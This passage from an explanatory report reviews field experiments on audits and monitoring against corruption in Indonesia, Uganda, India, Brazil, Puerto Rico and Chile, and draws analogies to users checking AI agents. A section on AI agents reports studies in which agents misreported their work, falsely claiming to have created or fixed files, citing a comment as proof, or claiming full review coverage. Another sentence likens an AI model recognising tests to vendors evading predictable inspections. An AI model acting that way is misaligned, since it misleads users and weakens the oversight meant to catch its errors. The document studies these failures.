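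Olken grouped the subdistricts by district and by years in the programme, then drew lots within each group. Comparing roads only within these groups reduces the estimate from 8.5 to 4.8 points, with a p-value of 0.123. The drop comes mainly from losing villages. In 13 of the 50 groups, the usable villages were either all audited or all unaudited, so they add nothing to this comparison. When Olken repeated the simpler analysis without those 13 groups, the estimate was also close to 4.8 points. With the smaller works included, fewer villages drop out, and the comparison within groups gives a fall of 9.0 points with a p-value of 0.008.

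Other estimates are close to the main result. The estimate for the road is 7.6 points after adjusting for differences between the engineering teams. In Olken's additional tables, it is 7.5 points after adjusting for ten village characteristics and 7.4 points in an analysis of medians, which a few extreme villages cannot distort. Control villages close to an audited village had about as much money missing as those further away, so there is no sign that the threat of audits had an effect across subdistrict boundaries. Olken summarizes the average effect as about eight points, or roughly 30 percent of the level in control villages. That is a reasonable summary, although the road figures alone are also consistent with a much smaller effect.

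Olken's spending data suggest that the committees reduced the gap by putting more into the roads, not simply by keeping more careful accounts. He compared reported and actual spending with the budgets, which the villages had fixed before they heard about the audits. Relative to budget, reported spending was about 1 percent higher in the audit villages than in the control villages, and estimated actual spending was about 6 percent higher. Neither difference is statistically significant.

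### The threat did most of the work

The case for deterrence rests on a comparison of villages that auditors visited early with those still waiting for a visit. Missing expenditures were not clearly lower in the visited villages, and in the simplest comparison the two groups differed by 0.03 of a percentage point. When Olken excluded the villages visited early, the estimated reduction in missing road expenditures from audits was still 8.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.067.

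This is good evidence for deterrence, but it does not rule out some correction. The standard error on the difference between visited and waiting villages is 4.4 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of the visits. The waiting villages were also in the same subdistricts as the visited ones, and officials within a subdistrict talk often, so many probably knew that the auditors had come. The experiment therefore tested an announcement backed by an official letter and by audits nearby, and an announcement alone might have had less effect.

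The audits also did not change the inexpensive features of the roads, which is further evidence that they reduced theft rather than improved the builders' skill.

### Why about a fifth was still missing

Even when an audit was certain, about 19 percent of spending on the road was unaccounted for. Some of this may be measurement error, since the estimated level depends on the test roads. But under the deterrence condition, people may also steal when they know an audit is coming, if auditors rarely detect theft or if those caught face few consequences.

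One possible explanation is that the auditors were corrupt. According to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, people often considered the audit agency corrupt. The auditors' reports did contain real information, however. Olken tested their work by having the engineers fill in the same checklist, and the two sets of scores were positively related for both the project's physical state and its administration. In villages where the auditors gave an administrative score one standard deviation better, 5.5 percentage points less money was missing.

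However, that information came from the paperwork. The auditors' scores for the physical state of the project were not clearly related to missing expenditures. An inspector can see a badly graded surface, but can easily miss a layer of rock that is a few centimetres too thin without digging and measuring as the engineers did.

The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages. The most common concerned procedure:

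| Finding | Share of audited villages |
|---|---|
| Daily spending ledger not kept according to the rules | 50% |
| Purchasing or tendering rules not followed | 38% |
| Too little documentation that materials had arrived | 28% |
| Missing receipts for spending | 17% |
| Too little documentation of wage payments | 4% |

In one village, the auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. That is suspicious, but the cement might still have gone into the project. The auditors also found some kind of problem in nine villages out of ten, so finding one does little to distinguish dishonest committees from disorganised ones. The detection rate that matters for the deterrence condition was therefore well below 90 percent.

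Punishment in the courts was weak too, but village heads had more to fear from voters. In a 2005 working paper, Olken used the timing of elections to test whether this mattered. Where the head faced an election within two years, the audits reduced missing expenditures by about 31 percentage points more than elsewhere. The effect was largest where the previous election had been close, and it disappeared when the next one was more than two years away. In the published paper, Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of spending was missing in audited villages with an election coming up.

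These results fit the theory well but are much less certain than the main result. The standard error on the 31-point estimate is almost 18 points, and election dates were not randomly assigned, so villages with early elections may have differed in other ways. *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits*, J-PAL's review of 20 randomised evaluations and one quasi-experimental study, provides some support from other settings. Audits were more effective where the institutions responsible for punishment were credible, and where the media and elections amplified the results.

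### More jobs for officials' relatives

The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not whether the paid workers were related to the people in charge. To check this, Olken surveyed 3,386 households, asking whether anyone had worked on the road for pay and whether they were related to a village official or the head of the project.

About 30 percent of households had done paid work on the road. In the control villages, officials' relatives were 2 percentage points less likely to have done so than similar households without such ties. In the audited villages, they were about 6 points more likely, a change of 7.9 points with a standard error of 3.4. For relatives of the project head, the change was 13.8 points with a standard error of 6.0. Only about 6 percent of respondents were related to the project head, so the 13.8-point estimate is based on fairly few households.

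Olken considers two explanations. Officials who found it too risky to steal gravel may have given jobs to relatives instead, which the auditors did not examine. A job for a cousin is worth less to an official than cash, but it is safer. Alternatively, a committee that wanted to pass its audit may have hired people it trusted to work hard, or whose skills it knew, and many of those people would be relatives.

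If trust was the reason, audits should also have led committees to hire more people with many social connections, since those connections give a worker a reputation to protect. Olken found no significant increase in such hiring. Officials' relatives were also more likely than otherwise similar people to have the better-paid skilled jobs. This could be favouritism, or the relatives could have been more skilled. Olken leans towards favouritism but calls the evidence suggestive and "by no means definitive".

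If the first explanation is right, the fall in missing expenditures overstates the fall in corruption. Hiring a relative who does the work he is paid for creates no gap between the spending in the accounts and what the road cost, so Olken's main measure does not capture favouritism in hiring. Olken did not put a value on these jobs, and the cost-benefit calculation leaves them out.

### What the audits cost and what they were worth

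Olken estimated the costs and benefits of auditing one village, in US dollars. The items do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Item | Value per village |
|---|---|
| Direct cost of the audit, including auditors' pay | −335 |
| Economic cost of the taxes that pay for it | −134 |
| Villagers' time at extra meetings | −31 |
| Money that officials no longer took | −468 |
| Longer life of the road | +1,165 |
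| Extra wages for workers | +86 |
| Change in other spending | −37 |
| Net benefit | +245 |

The $468 counts as a cost because this version of the calculation gives a dollar the same value whoever receives it, including a corrupt official. Giving more weight to gains for poorer people raises the net benefit to just over $500.

Almost all of the benefit comes from the longer life of the road. An earlier World Bank evaluation estimated a road's yearly benefits at 33 percent of its cost. Olken assumed that a road would normally last seven years and that each percent of materials stolen would shorten its life by a tenth of a year. One percent of the materials accounts for about 0.7 percent of the road's cost. A tenth of a year's benefits is worth about 2.3 percent of that cost, after discounting at 5 percent a year because the loss comes seven years later. Olken therefore calculated that each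 dollar of stolen materials destroys $3.41 of benefits.

If everything else in the table stays the same, the net benefit disappears once a dollar of material is worth less than about $2.70 to the village. If the officials' loss does not count as a cost, the break-even value falls to about $1.30. The amount of extra material is also uncertain, because the estimated increase in spending on materials was not statistically significant.

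J-PAL describes the $1,165 as an improvement in labour and materials, which makes the physical change sound larger than it was. At $3.41 of benefit for each dollar, the extra materials cost only about $340. The rest is the estimated value of being able to use the road for longer.

Olken also offers a simpler comparison that avoids assumptions about how long roads last. The audits reduced theft by $468 per village and cost $335, or $366 including the villagers' time. A government that cares only about recovering its money would still gain about $100 to $130 per village. However, the estimated reduction in theft has the same wide margin of error as before.

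These results come from a single round of audits. Olken warns that if the same auditors kept returning to the same villages, they might get to know the people there well enough to make bribery easier. Rotating the auditors could help. Over several years, closer scrutiny might also change who volunteers to run the projects, which a one-year trial could not measure.

### Only two audit probabilities

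The experiment compared an audit probability of about 4 percent with one of 100 percent, and no village faced anything in between. It therefore shows that raising the probability from 4 to 100 percent was worth more than it cost, but not that 100 percent was the best choice.

Olken suggests that checking half or even a quarter of the villages might achieve most of the benefit of checking them all, and cites a study of call centre workers in which additional monitoring had diminishing returns. If so, an intermediate rate could be better value, since the cost of auditing rises roughly in proportion to the number of audits. This is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the road data.

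If theft falls in a straight line as the audit probability rises, auditing a quarter of the villages would reduce missing expenditures by about 2 percentage points instead of 8.5. If Olken's suggestion is right, it would achieve most of the 8.5-point reduction. The deterrence condition allows for a third pattern. If every committee had a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, and auditors detected half of all theft, committees would be deterred only once the audit probability passed 40 percent. Auditing a quarter of the villages would then deter nobody, while auditing half would deter everyone. Real committees differ in what they can gain and what they fear, so theft would fall more gradually, but where the drop occurred and how steep it was would depend on differences that Olken did not measure.

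## Asking residents and users to check the work

Government auditors visited a village for two days, while the people who would use the road lived beside it, and many had helped build it. Grassroots monitoring tries to use this advantage by having the people the work is meant to serve check it. Residents have their own reasons to want a good road, and they cost much less than auditors. Olken tested the idea in the same 608 villages.

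### More people at the meetings

Each committee held three meetings, open to everyone, to account for its spending, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation. The village head normally issues the invitations, so a head with something to hide can fill the meeting with supporters. Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, enough for about half the households, and gave the committee $5 or $8 for the extra snacks.

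Households in 199 villages received only the invitations, those in another 202 also received an anonymous comment form, and those in 207 received neither. The form had three multiple-choice questions about the project and two open ones. Villagers put it in a sealed box at a school or shop, and a fieldworker read a summary of the answers aloud at the meeting. The form was meant to let people criticise the project without fear of retaliation.

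The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or 40 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from villagers with no position in the village or the project, whose number rose from 16 to 29. Villagers also filled in about 140 comment forms per meeting, with slightly more praise than criticism.

The meetings changed much less. On average, less than one extra person spoke. The chance that a meeting discussed a possible case of corruption rose by 2.7 percentage points, making it about one and a half times as high as in the control villages. Only 3 percent of all meetings took serious action, such as demanding money back, replacing a supplier or asking for an outside audit. The comment forms raised the chance of serious action by 1.5 percentage points, while invitations alone had no effect on it. The forms did not bring more corruption problems into the discussion than the invitations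 did. Olken suggests that they helped by showing villagers how many neighbours shared a complaint, which made it easier to side with whoever raised it.

Missing expenditures on the road fell by 2.1 percentage points with invitations alone and by 2.2 points with invitations and forms, compared with 8.5 points with audits. Neither invitation result is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for invitations alone runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5, so a useful effect is possible, but the trial provides little evidence of one.

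### Workers guarded their wages

The average effect is small, but the effects on wages and materials differ. The table shows missing expenditures in percent, with villages that received neither invitations nor forms as the control group.

| Treatment and type of spending | Control villages | Treated villages | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations: materials | 20.9 | 22.1 | +1.4 | 3.8 |
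| Invitations: unskilled labour | 36.9 | 18.0 | −18.7 | 9.8 |
| Invitations and forms: materials | 20.9 | 18.0 | −2.8 | 3.4 |
| Invitations and forms: unskilled labour | 36.9 | 26.7 | −9.9 | 8.7 |

Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.10. In an analysis of medians, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant, so a few extreme villages may account for part of the result. Materials made up roughly 70 percent of road spending and unskilled labour only 20 percent, so a large fall in missing wages barely changed the total amount missing.

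Olken's preferred explanation is that workers had a private reason to guard their pay. If a volunteer learned at a meeting that the committee had billed the project for volunteers' labour, the natural remedy was to pay the volunteers, including the one who had found out.

Nobody had a comparable reason to guard the gravel. If $1,000 worth of it goes missing in a village of 2,500 adults, each adult loses 40 cents, and anyone who raises the matter has to face the committee alone. All the villagers would benefit if someone checked, but each would rather leave it to somebody else, which economists call free-riding.

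Olken gives two reasons to doubt the alternative explanation that missing wages are easier to notice than missing rock. In a household survey, villagers suspected more corruption where the committee had overstated the price of materials, but their suspicions were essentially unrelated to how much money was missing from wages. The invitations also reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Olken treats this second result as speculative because committees chose where to hire.

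The survey suggests that villagers were no better informed about wages than about materials, but it does not show that they knew about the missing rock, and their suspicions did not track how much material was missing. The meetings may have given workers the information they lacked. A worker who was not paid knows that, and needs only to hear that the accounts list a wage to spot the discrepancy, whereas no villager had similar knowledge about the depth of the rock.

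### Who handed out the forms

Another lottery determined in each village whether schoolchildren took the invitations and forms home or neighbourhood heads, who are part of the village government, handed them out. The method made no clear difference for invitations alone. But with comment forms, missing road expenditures were 7.0 points lower than in the control villages when the forms went through schools, and 2.5 points higher when they went through neighbourhood heads. Across Olken's analyses, the reduction with schools ranges from 5.2 to 8.6 points, and the p-value for the difference between the two methods ranges from 0.006 to 0.119.

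The reason may be that neighbourhood heads gave the forms to people who would be kind about the project. This is an example of elite capture, in which powerful local people gain control of a process meant to restrain them. On a scale from 0 to 1, villagers rated the project 0.43 on average when the heads had distributed the forms and 0.39 when schools had, although more money was missing in the first group. A ministry that read only the comments would have thought that the villages with more money missing had the better projects.

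The reduction with schools is almost as large as the effect of an audit that was certain to happen, but it is less reliable because only about a sixth of the villages received forms this way. It is also hard to square with free-riding. Wages were such a small share of spending that a fall of seven points could hardly have come from wages alone, so some of it probably came from materials. Filling in an anonymous form at home takes little effort and carries little risk, so people may be willing to do it even for a shared road.

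### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

The best-known success of grassroots monitoring was in health care. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports a randomised trial in Uganda in which local organisations held two rounds of village meetings about the public clinic. A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more closely, the quality of care had improved and fewer young children were dying.

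Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed that programme as closely as they could on a larger scale. Their main comparison covers 187 clinics and 7,288 households. Facilitators gave residents and staff a report card that compared their clinic with the district average. They helped each group draw up a plan, then brought the two together to agree on what each would do. Community meetings had about 100 people on average, and the facilitators came back every six months.

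Twenty months later, residents were not monitoring their clinics any more than before. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small increase. The programme also did not change how often people used the clinics or how many children died. Care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, which is below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. For example, clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs.

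Since residents had not stepped up their monitoring, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced the staff directly. Staff may have felt watched, or the comparison with other clinics may have motivated them. Where local government health officials attended the meetings, the effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large. Unlike patients, these officials could discipline the staff. But the officials were not assigned to meetings at random, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so this is only weak evidence that supervision from above mattered more.

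Patients also had trouble knowing whom to blame. In the survey, 88 percent of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important reason for poor care. But a patient who finds the shelf empty can't tell whether a nurse sold the medicine or the government never delivered it.

Raffler and colleagues suggest that the earlier trial did so much better because child mortality was higher when it began. In 2004, 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when the later programme began. In the later trial, child deaths also fell among the clinics where child mortality had been highest. This may explain the difference in health outcomes, but it does not explain why residents put more pressure on clinics only in the earlier trial. Raffler and colleagues compare similar programmes in six settings. Of the five that measured citizen pressure,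 only the 2009 trial found an increase. In Sierra Leone, where child mortality was even higher, clinic use rose and child deaths fell even though citizen pressure did not increase.

### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

In May 2018, the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques to 5.7 million farmers, with an agricultural officer managing the distribution in each subdistrict. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the government to test a simple check on these officers, which they describe in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021). They randomly selected about a quarter of the 498 officers. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video conference that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether and when the cheque had arrived, and that the officers' supervisors would see the results.

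In the other subdistricts, 83 percent of farmers received their money. The announcement raised that share by 1.3 percentage points, which reduced the number of unpaid farmers by 7.8 percent. The share paid before the monsoon, when farmers needed to buy seed and fertiliser, rose by 2.4 points from 69 percent. The gains were modest, but the programme cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

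Muralidharan and colleagues measured these results from bank records for all the farmers, so an officer could not improve them by coaching people on what to tell the call centre. Only about 60 percent of farmers had a listed mobile number, but the researchers found no sign that officers neglected the rest.

The timing again suggests deterrence. Payments improved soon after the announcement. By the time the first performance reports came out, farmers had already received nearly 95 percent of the cheques they would ever get, and the reports brought no further change. The government attached no formal reward or penalty to the results, so officers apparently cared about what their superiors and colleagues would think.

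Farmers' answers agreed with the bank records 88.6 percent of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to identify officers who need prompting, but think serious action against an officer may require several rounds of data.

Calling people also produces a fairer sample than waiting for them to complain. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32 percent of the food never reaches them. But the programme registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

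The table compares these cases by what the checkers had at stake, what they had to find out, and who could act on their findings.

| Work to be checked | Stake of the person checking | Fact to establish | Who could act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in Java | Their own pay | Whether the project had paid them | The village meeting, which had to approve further funds | Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points |
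| Road materials in Java | A tiny share of a better road | How much rock was under the surface | The same meeting | No clear change |
| Ugandan clinics, later trial | Better care for everyone nearby | Whether poor care was the staff's fault | Health officials, who did not always attend | No extra monitoring, slightly better care |
| Cheques in Telangana | Their own payment | Whether the cheque had arrived | The officer's superiors | 7.8 percent fewer unpaid farmers |

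Grassroots checks worked best when people had their own money at stake, could answer from personal knowledge and could report to someone with some authority. There are too few trials to tell how much each condition contributed. The private stake may have mattered least in Telangana, because the call centre phoned the farmers, who only had to answer.

### What users notice about AI agents

A user who gives an AI agent a task meets some of these conditions. They usually want the result for their own purposes and can reject bad work immediately. It is less clear whether they can tell when a report is false.

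For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and sorted these failures into 23 kinds. In 679 of them (10.3 percent), the agent misreported its own actions. This was the fourth most common kind of failure, after continuing without making progress, ignoring instructions and departing from the agreed procedure.

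The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure, then said whether each had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally rated the more serious failures as less easy to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Misreported actions were among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

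These ratings are opinions about what people would notice, and the study did not test what they did notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than participants who only found it plausible did. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who don't easily notice a failure may not know it has happened to them.

Users also forget much of what they notice. Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to describe a failure from memory. Of the 73 participants, 36 gave a specific example, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Of those later asked about excessive flattery or apology, 81 percent had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Failures that more participants had experienced were not recalled more often unprompted, nor were they reported more often on Reddit. A developer who relied on complaints to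 learn which failures are common would therefore be misled, as would an official who judged India's food programme by its complaints.

In the examples that Mittal and colleagues give, users typically discover a false report when they inspect the work themselves, after the agent has announced success. The researchers did not measure how long false reports went unnoticed. In one scenario, which a language model wrote from real posts, an agent says that it has created a document and corrected three others. The user opens the files and finds the new one empty and the others unchanged. The user then redoes the work and spends more time checking every other success message from that session.

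An empty file is like an unpaid wage: the user needs the file and can see right away that it is empty. A button that does nothing is just as easy to catch. A customer will also notice if a promised refund never comes, but perhaps not for days.

How thoroughly an agent has read or checked something is hard for users to see, like the depth of the gravel. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, an agent could claim full coverage in its brief whether it had opened every file or skipped 22 of them. The user may discover the gap only when something in an unread file causes trouble, and may then find it hard to connect the trouble with the report. Free-riding can also return when many people share the consequences. A developer who adds an agent's code to a large project without checking it saves time, while everyone who uses the project is exposed to any hidden fault.

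An agent can also influence what the user checks, somewhat as the neighbourhood heads influenced who filled in the forms. In another scenario, a user asks whether the program actually uses a new validation function. The agent says yes and cites a line of code, but that line contains only a comment. This user opened the file and searched the rest of the code, but someone who accepted the citation as proof would not have discovered this. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the software around the agent should supply evidence such as screenshots or short replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account.

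After a failure, participants most often changed the instructions they gave the agent. When the agent had misrepresented something, they tended to start checking its work by hand. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than other participants did, and were more willing to keep delegating. This may be partly because the study recruited frequent users, so people who had given up on agents were unlikely to take part.

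One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, now reads the list of changed lines before accepting any work instead of relying on the agent's summary. The list shows every line the agent altered, so it is a good check on edits, but it doesn't help with a review, where there may be no changes and the user wants to know what the agent read.

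## Random and predictable inspections: Brazil, Puerto Rico and Chile

A government that cannot audit everyone has to decide how many people to audit and how much to tell them in advance. Olken's study of Javanese roads compared a small chance of an audit with a certain one, so it doesn't show what a moderate chance would do. Later studies from Brazil, Puerto Rico and Chile tested some of the cases in between, including how people behave when they can guess when the inspector will come.

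### A televised lottery in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. It used the machines that draw the numbers for a national lottery, and television stations broadcast the results. By July 2010 it had held 33 draws, and the later ones picked 60 municipalities each. Within a week of a draw, a team of about ten auditors arrived and spent two weeks examining how the municipality had used federal money over the previous two or three years. Their report went to prosecutors, the local legislature and the media.

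Each of Brazil's roughly 5,500 municipalities had about a 5 percent chance of an audit in any year. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), Zamboni and Litschig worked with the CGU to raise that chance for some of them. In May 2009, the agency publicly drew 120 municipalities, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to their mayors to say so. For one year, these municipalities therefore had a 25 percent chance of an audit.

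The mayors knew when the second draw would take place, but this helped them little because the auditors would examine purchases going back to January 2009. An official could not keep eleven months of theft out of the audit by behaving honestly in the twelfth.

In May 2010, the CGU audited 30 municipalities from the high-risk group and 30 from the rest of the country. Zamboni and Litschig added to their sample 60 others that the agency had drawn two months earlier at the ordinary risk of audit. The table shows some of the results.

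| Outcome | At 5 percent risk | Change at 25 percent risk | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | −10 points | −17 to −4 |
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 points | −25 to −5 |
| Households that a health worker visits less than once a month | 50% | About zero | −21 to +21 |
| Families receiving the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | About zero | −6 to +7 |

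The evidence for a fall in irregular purchases is stronger than the evidence for a fall in the money involved. The auditors gave no amount for 76 percent of the purchasing irregularities, so Zamboni and Litschig counted the whole sum under inspection as "involved". Where the auditors did give an amount, it averaged about 40 percent of the sum under inspection. When Zamboni and Litschig used only the stated amounts, the fall was proportionally similar but not statistically significant.

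Nearly all of the improvement came from purchases where officials could limit who competed, for example by inviting bids only from firms of their choice. At the ordinary audit risk, 37 percent of these purchases showed evidence of corruption, and the higher risk reduced that by about 19 percentage points. In open auctions, 20 percent of purchases showed such evidence at the ordinary risk, and the higher risk did not clearly change that.

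Zamboni and Litschig had to rely on the auditors' findings because they had no independent engineers like Olken's. Officials who expected an audit may have hidden corruption better instead of reducing it. But the fall was similar when the researchers counted only irregularities that are hard to hide, such as using a less competitive procedure than the law requires. They also could not see whether officials stole more from funds the CGU doesn't audit, or waited until the risk went back to 5 percent. The audited federal money was only about a third of municipal revenue. Municipalities in the high-risk group did not shift their spending between sectors or years, which makes large-scale displacement less likely but does not rule it out.

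Raising the audit risk by 20 percentage points in 120 municipalities took 24 extra audits, at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. The researchers estimate that the money involved in corruption fell by about $60 million. Most of the municipalities that changed their behaviour were not audited. Even if only a tenth of the $60 million would have been wasted or stolen, the government saved $6 million. The programme would break even if the share were 2 percent.

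### Why the clinics did not improve

The same increase in audit risk did not clearly change any of the eight measures of health care, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement. There was plenty to improve. At the ordinary audit risk, 63 percent of households said the public health post was not usually open during its required hours, and 22 percent said a doctor had failed to see them when they needed one.

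Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to what happens after an audit. Purchasing officials have to document every step, so the auditors' findings can stand up in court, and a conviction can mean prison. If residents say that the clinic was closed and the nurse says that it was open, an auditor who arrives months later can't settle the matter. The worst that can happen to the nurse is dismissal. In the deterrence condition, the experiment raised *p* equally for both, but *d* and *L* were much lower for the nurse, so even with *p* five times higher, the expected penalty may still have been too small to deter.

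Cash benefits also did not change, but for the opposite reason. Few families were receiving money they were not entitled to, probably because neighbours and local administrators can easily see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns, so an audit added little to what they already knew.

These explanations fit the results, but the experiment did not vary penalties or the quality of evidence, so it could not test them directly. Purchasing officials may also have been more aware of the higher risk than health workers. Zamboni and Litschig doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the CGU sent its letter only to the mayor.

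### After the auditors leave

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the same lottery as Zamboni and Litschig but measured the effect of a past audit rather than a possible future one. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP, the sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so at least 292 of the audits were repeat visits. Because the lottery had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, the researchers could compare municipalities on a repeat visit with those on their first.

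A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by about 20 percent. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' choices to the data and attributed most of the fall in corruption to mayors expecting worse consequences outside elections, above all from the courts. They attributed less of it to elections, which can remove corrupt mayors or frighten the others. That split depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8 percent figure comes from a direct comparison. The lottery didn't make an audited town more likely to be audited again, but its mayor may have come to expect another audit or learned that findings can lead to prosecution.

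In Puerto Rico, by contrast, the comptroller's office audits the island's 78 municipalities in an order it fixed in the 1950s, so mayors can work out roughly when the auditors will come. Some audit reports come out before an election and others after. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compared the two groups of municipalities and found much less corruption where the report came out before the vote. Zamboni and Litschig put the difference at about 67 percent.

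The effect had disappeared by the next round of audits. Municipalities with well-timed reports were then as corrupt as the others, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who were responsive but still corruptible. A mayor who avoids corruption during a term when voters are about to see the accounts earns a good reputation, and can later steal more without losing office because of it.

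These audits still had some use even though mayors knew the dates in advance, because the auditors examined the years since their previous visit and voters could punish what they found. But other mayors knew that their report would come too late to affect the election. With a random order, every mayor would have faced some chance of a report just before the election. Nobody has tested whether a random order would reduce corruption overall.

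Puerto Rico audited its municipalities in a fixed order rather than by lottery. A later study, *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), suggests that the municipalities influenced one another. It estimates that reported corruption by mayors and vice mayors rose by 51 percent where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had a well-timed audit. If audits increase corruption in nearby towns, comparing audited towns with their neighbours overstates how much audits reduce corruption across the island.

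### Fish sellers who learned the routine

The timing of a visit matters far more when inspecting a market stall than when auditing accounts, because the inspector sees only what is there that morning, while two years of accounts can show an auditor what an official did on any day in that period.

Hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing has badly depleted it. Chile bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. Most customers buy it at outdoor markets called *ferias*. Groups of vendors move between neighbourhoods on a weekly schedule, for example selling at one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. Each group and its markets form a circuit.

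Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran an experiment with Chile's national fisheries service during the September 2015 hake ban. They randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Vendors caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited some circuits on a regular schedule, and the researchers varied the day for others. A separate random assignment determined whether inspectors came once a week or more often, usually twice.

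The researchers measured sales by sending mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties like the typical customer, who asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and did not know which markets were due for inspections.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls with fresh hake on display by 17.8 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a publicity campaign. When the researchers included hake that vendors had hidden or put on ice, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Counting only the hake that inspectors could see would have overstated the benefit.

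The table shows how the results varied with the schedule. Its first two rows and its last two rows divide the same 83 circuits in different ways.

| Inspections | Change in stalls selling any hake | Standard error | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 points | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable days | −19.2 points | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| More than one visit a week | −7.0 points | 9.5 | $17.79 |
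| One visit a week | −16.2 points | 9.0 | $4.13 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Varying the days cost about 10 percent more, because inspectors had to be available for longer, but it cost much less per fish saved. The costs per fish depend on the estimated reductions, and two of those cannot be distinguished from zero, so the higher figures in the last column are very uncertain.

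Vendors on a predictable schedule learned where the inspectors went and sold their hake elsewhere. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited than on those they had. The fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to visit, so this comparison is not randomised, but it agrees with the experimental result. An AI model that can recognise a test has much the same advantage as a vendor who knows which day the inspector comes.

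#### Can inspectors come too often?

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent visits backfired, but the difference they found could easily be chance (p = 0.28). It is safer to conclude that the extra visits brought no detectable benefit. Their explanation is still worth considering because the shoppers saw part of it happen.

After a visit, a vendor has reason to think inspectors are likely to come again, which discourages sales, but also knows what they look for, which makes evasion easier. Vendors learned to keep hake in a cooler behind the price board. They also put it on ice and said it came from the legal August catch, because inspectors tended to be lenient about frozen fish. Stalls with freezers were no more likely to offer "frozen" hake than stalls without, and many vendors told the shoppers that it was really fresh. By the end of September, nearly 70 percent of the stalls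 still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. In control markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected circuit, no vendors did either after inspections began.

An example with numbers from the researchers' simulations shows how the two lessons work against each other. If a day's hake sales bring a profit of 1, the fine is 18 and the vendor expects an inspector on one day in ten, selling openly is worth 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.8, so the vendor stops. If the vendor then learns a trick that costs 0.1 and avoids the fine in 70 percent of inspections, selling is worth 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 18 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the vendor starts again. In the notation of the deterrence condition, visits raise the vendor's estimate of *p*, but they also reduce *d*.

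The same calculation shows why frequent inspection may eventually work better. If the vendor expects an inspector on one day in five, even a hidden sale is worth −0.18. In the simulations, frequent visits work better at first, then worse while vendors are learning the tricks faster, then better again in the long run. The experiment lasted only a month, and the researchers had not specified their tests of the learning model in advance, so it supports varying the day much more strongly than visiting less often. Vendors would also have had less to learn if inspectors had stopped accepting the story about August fish.

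The researchers also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked people not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced the share of stalls selling any hake by about 13 percentage points, as much as inspections did on average, at a cost of $4.98 per fish. In circuits with only the campaign, no vendors hid or froze their hake, since doing so would not have helped them sell it to customers who no longer wanted it. The government chose to expand the campaign.

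### When the checklist penalises the better procedure

Audits can also lead people to change how they work, possibly for the worse. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) studied public purchasing in Chile with a regression discontinuity design. This method compares cases just on either side of a cut-off that affects who gets audited, because those cases should otherwise be similar.

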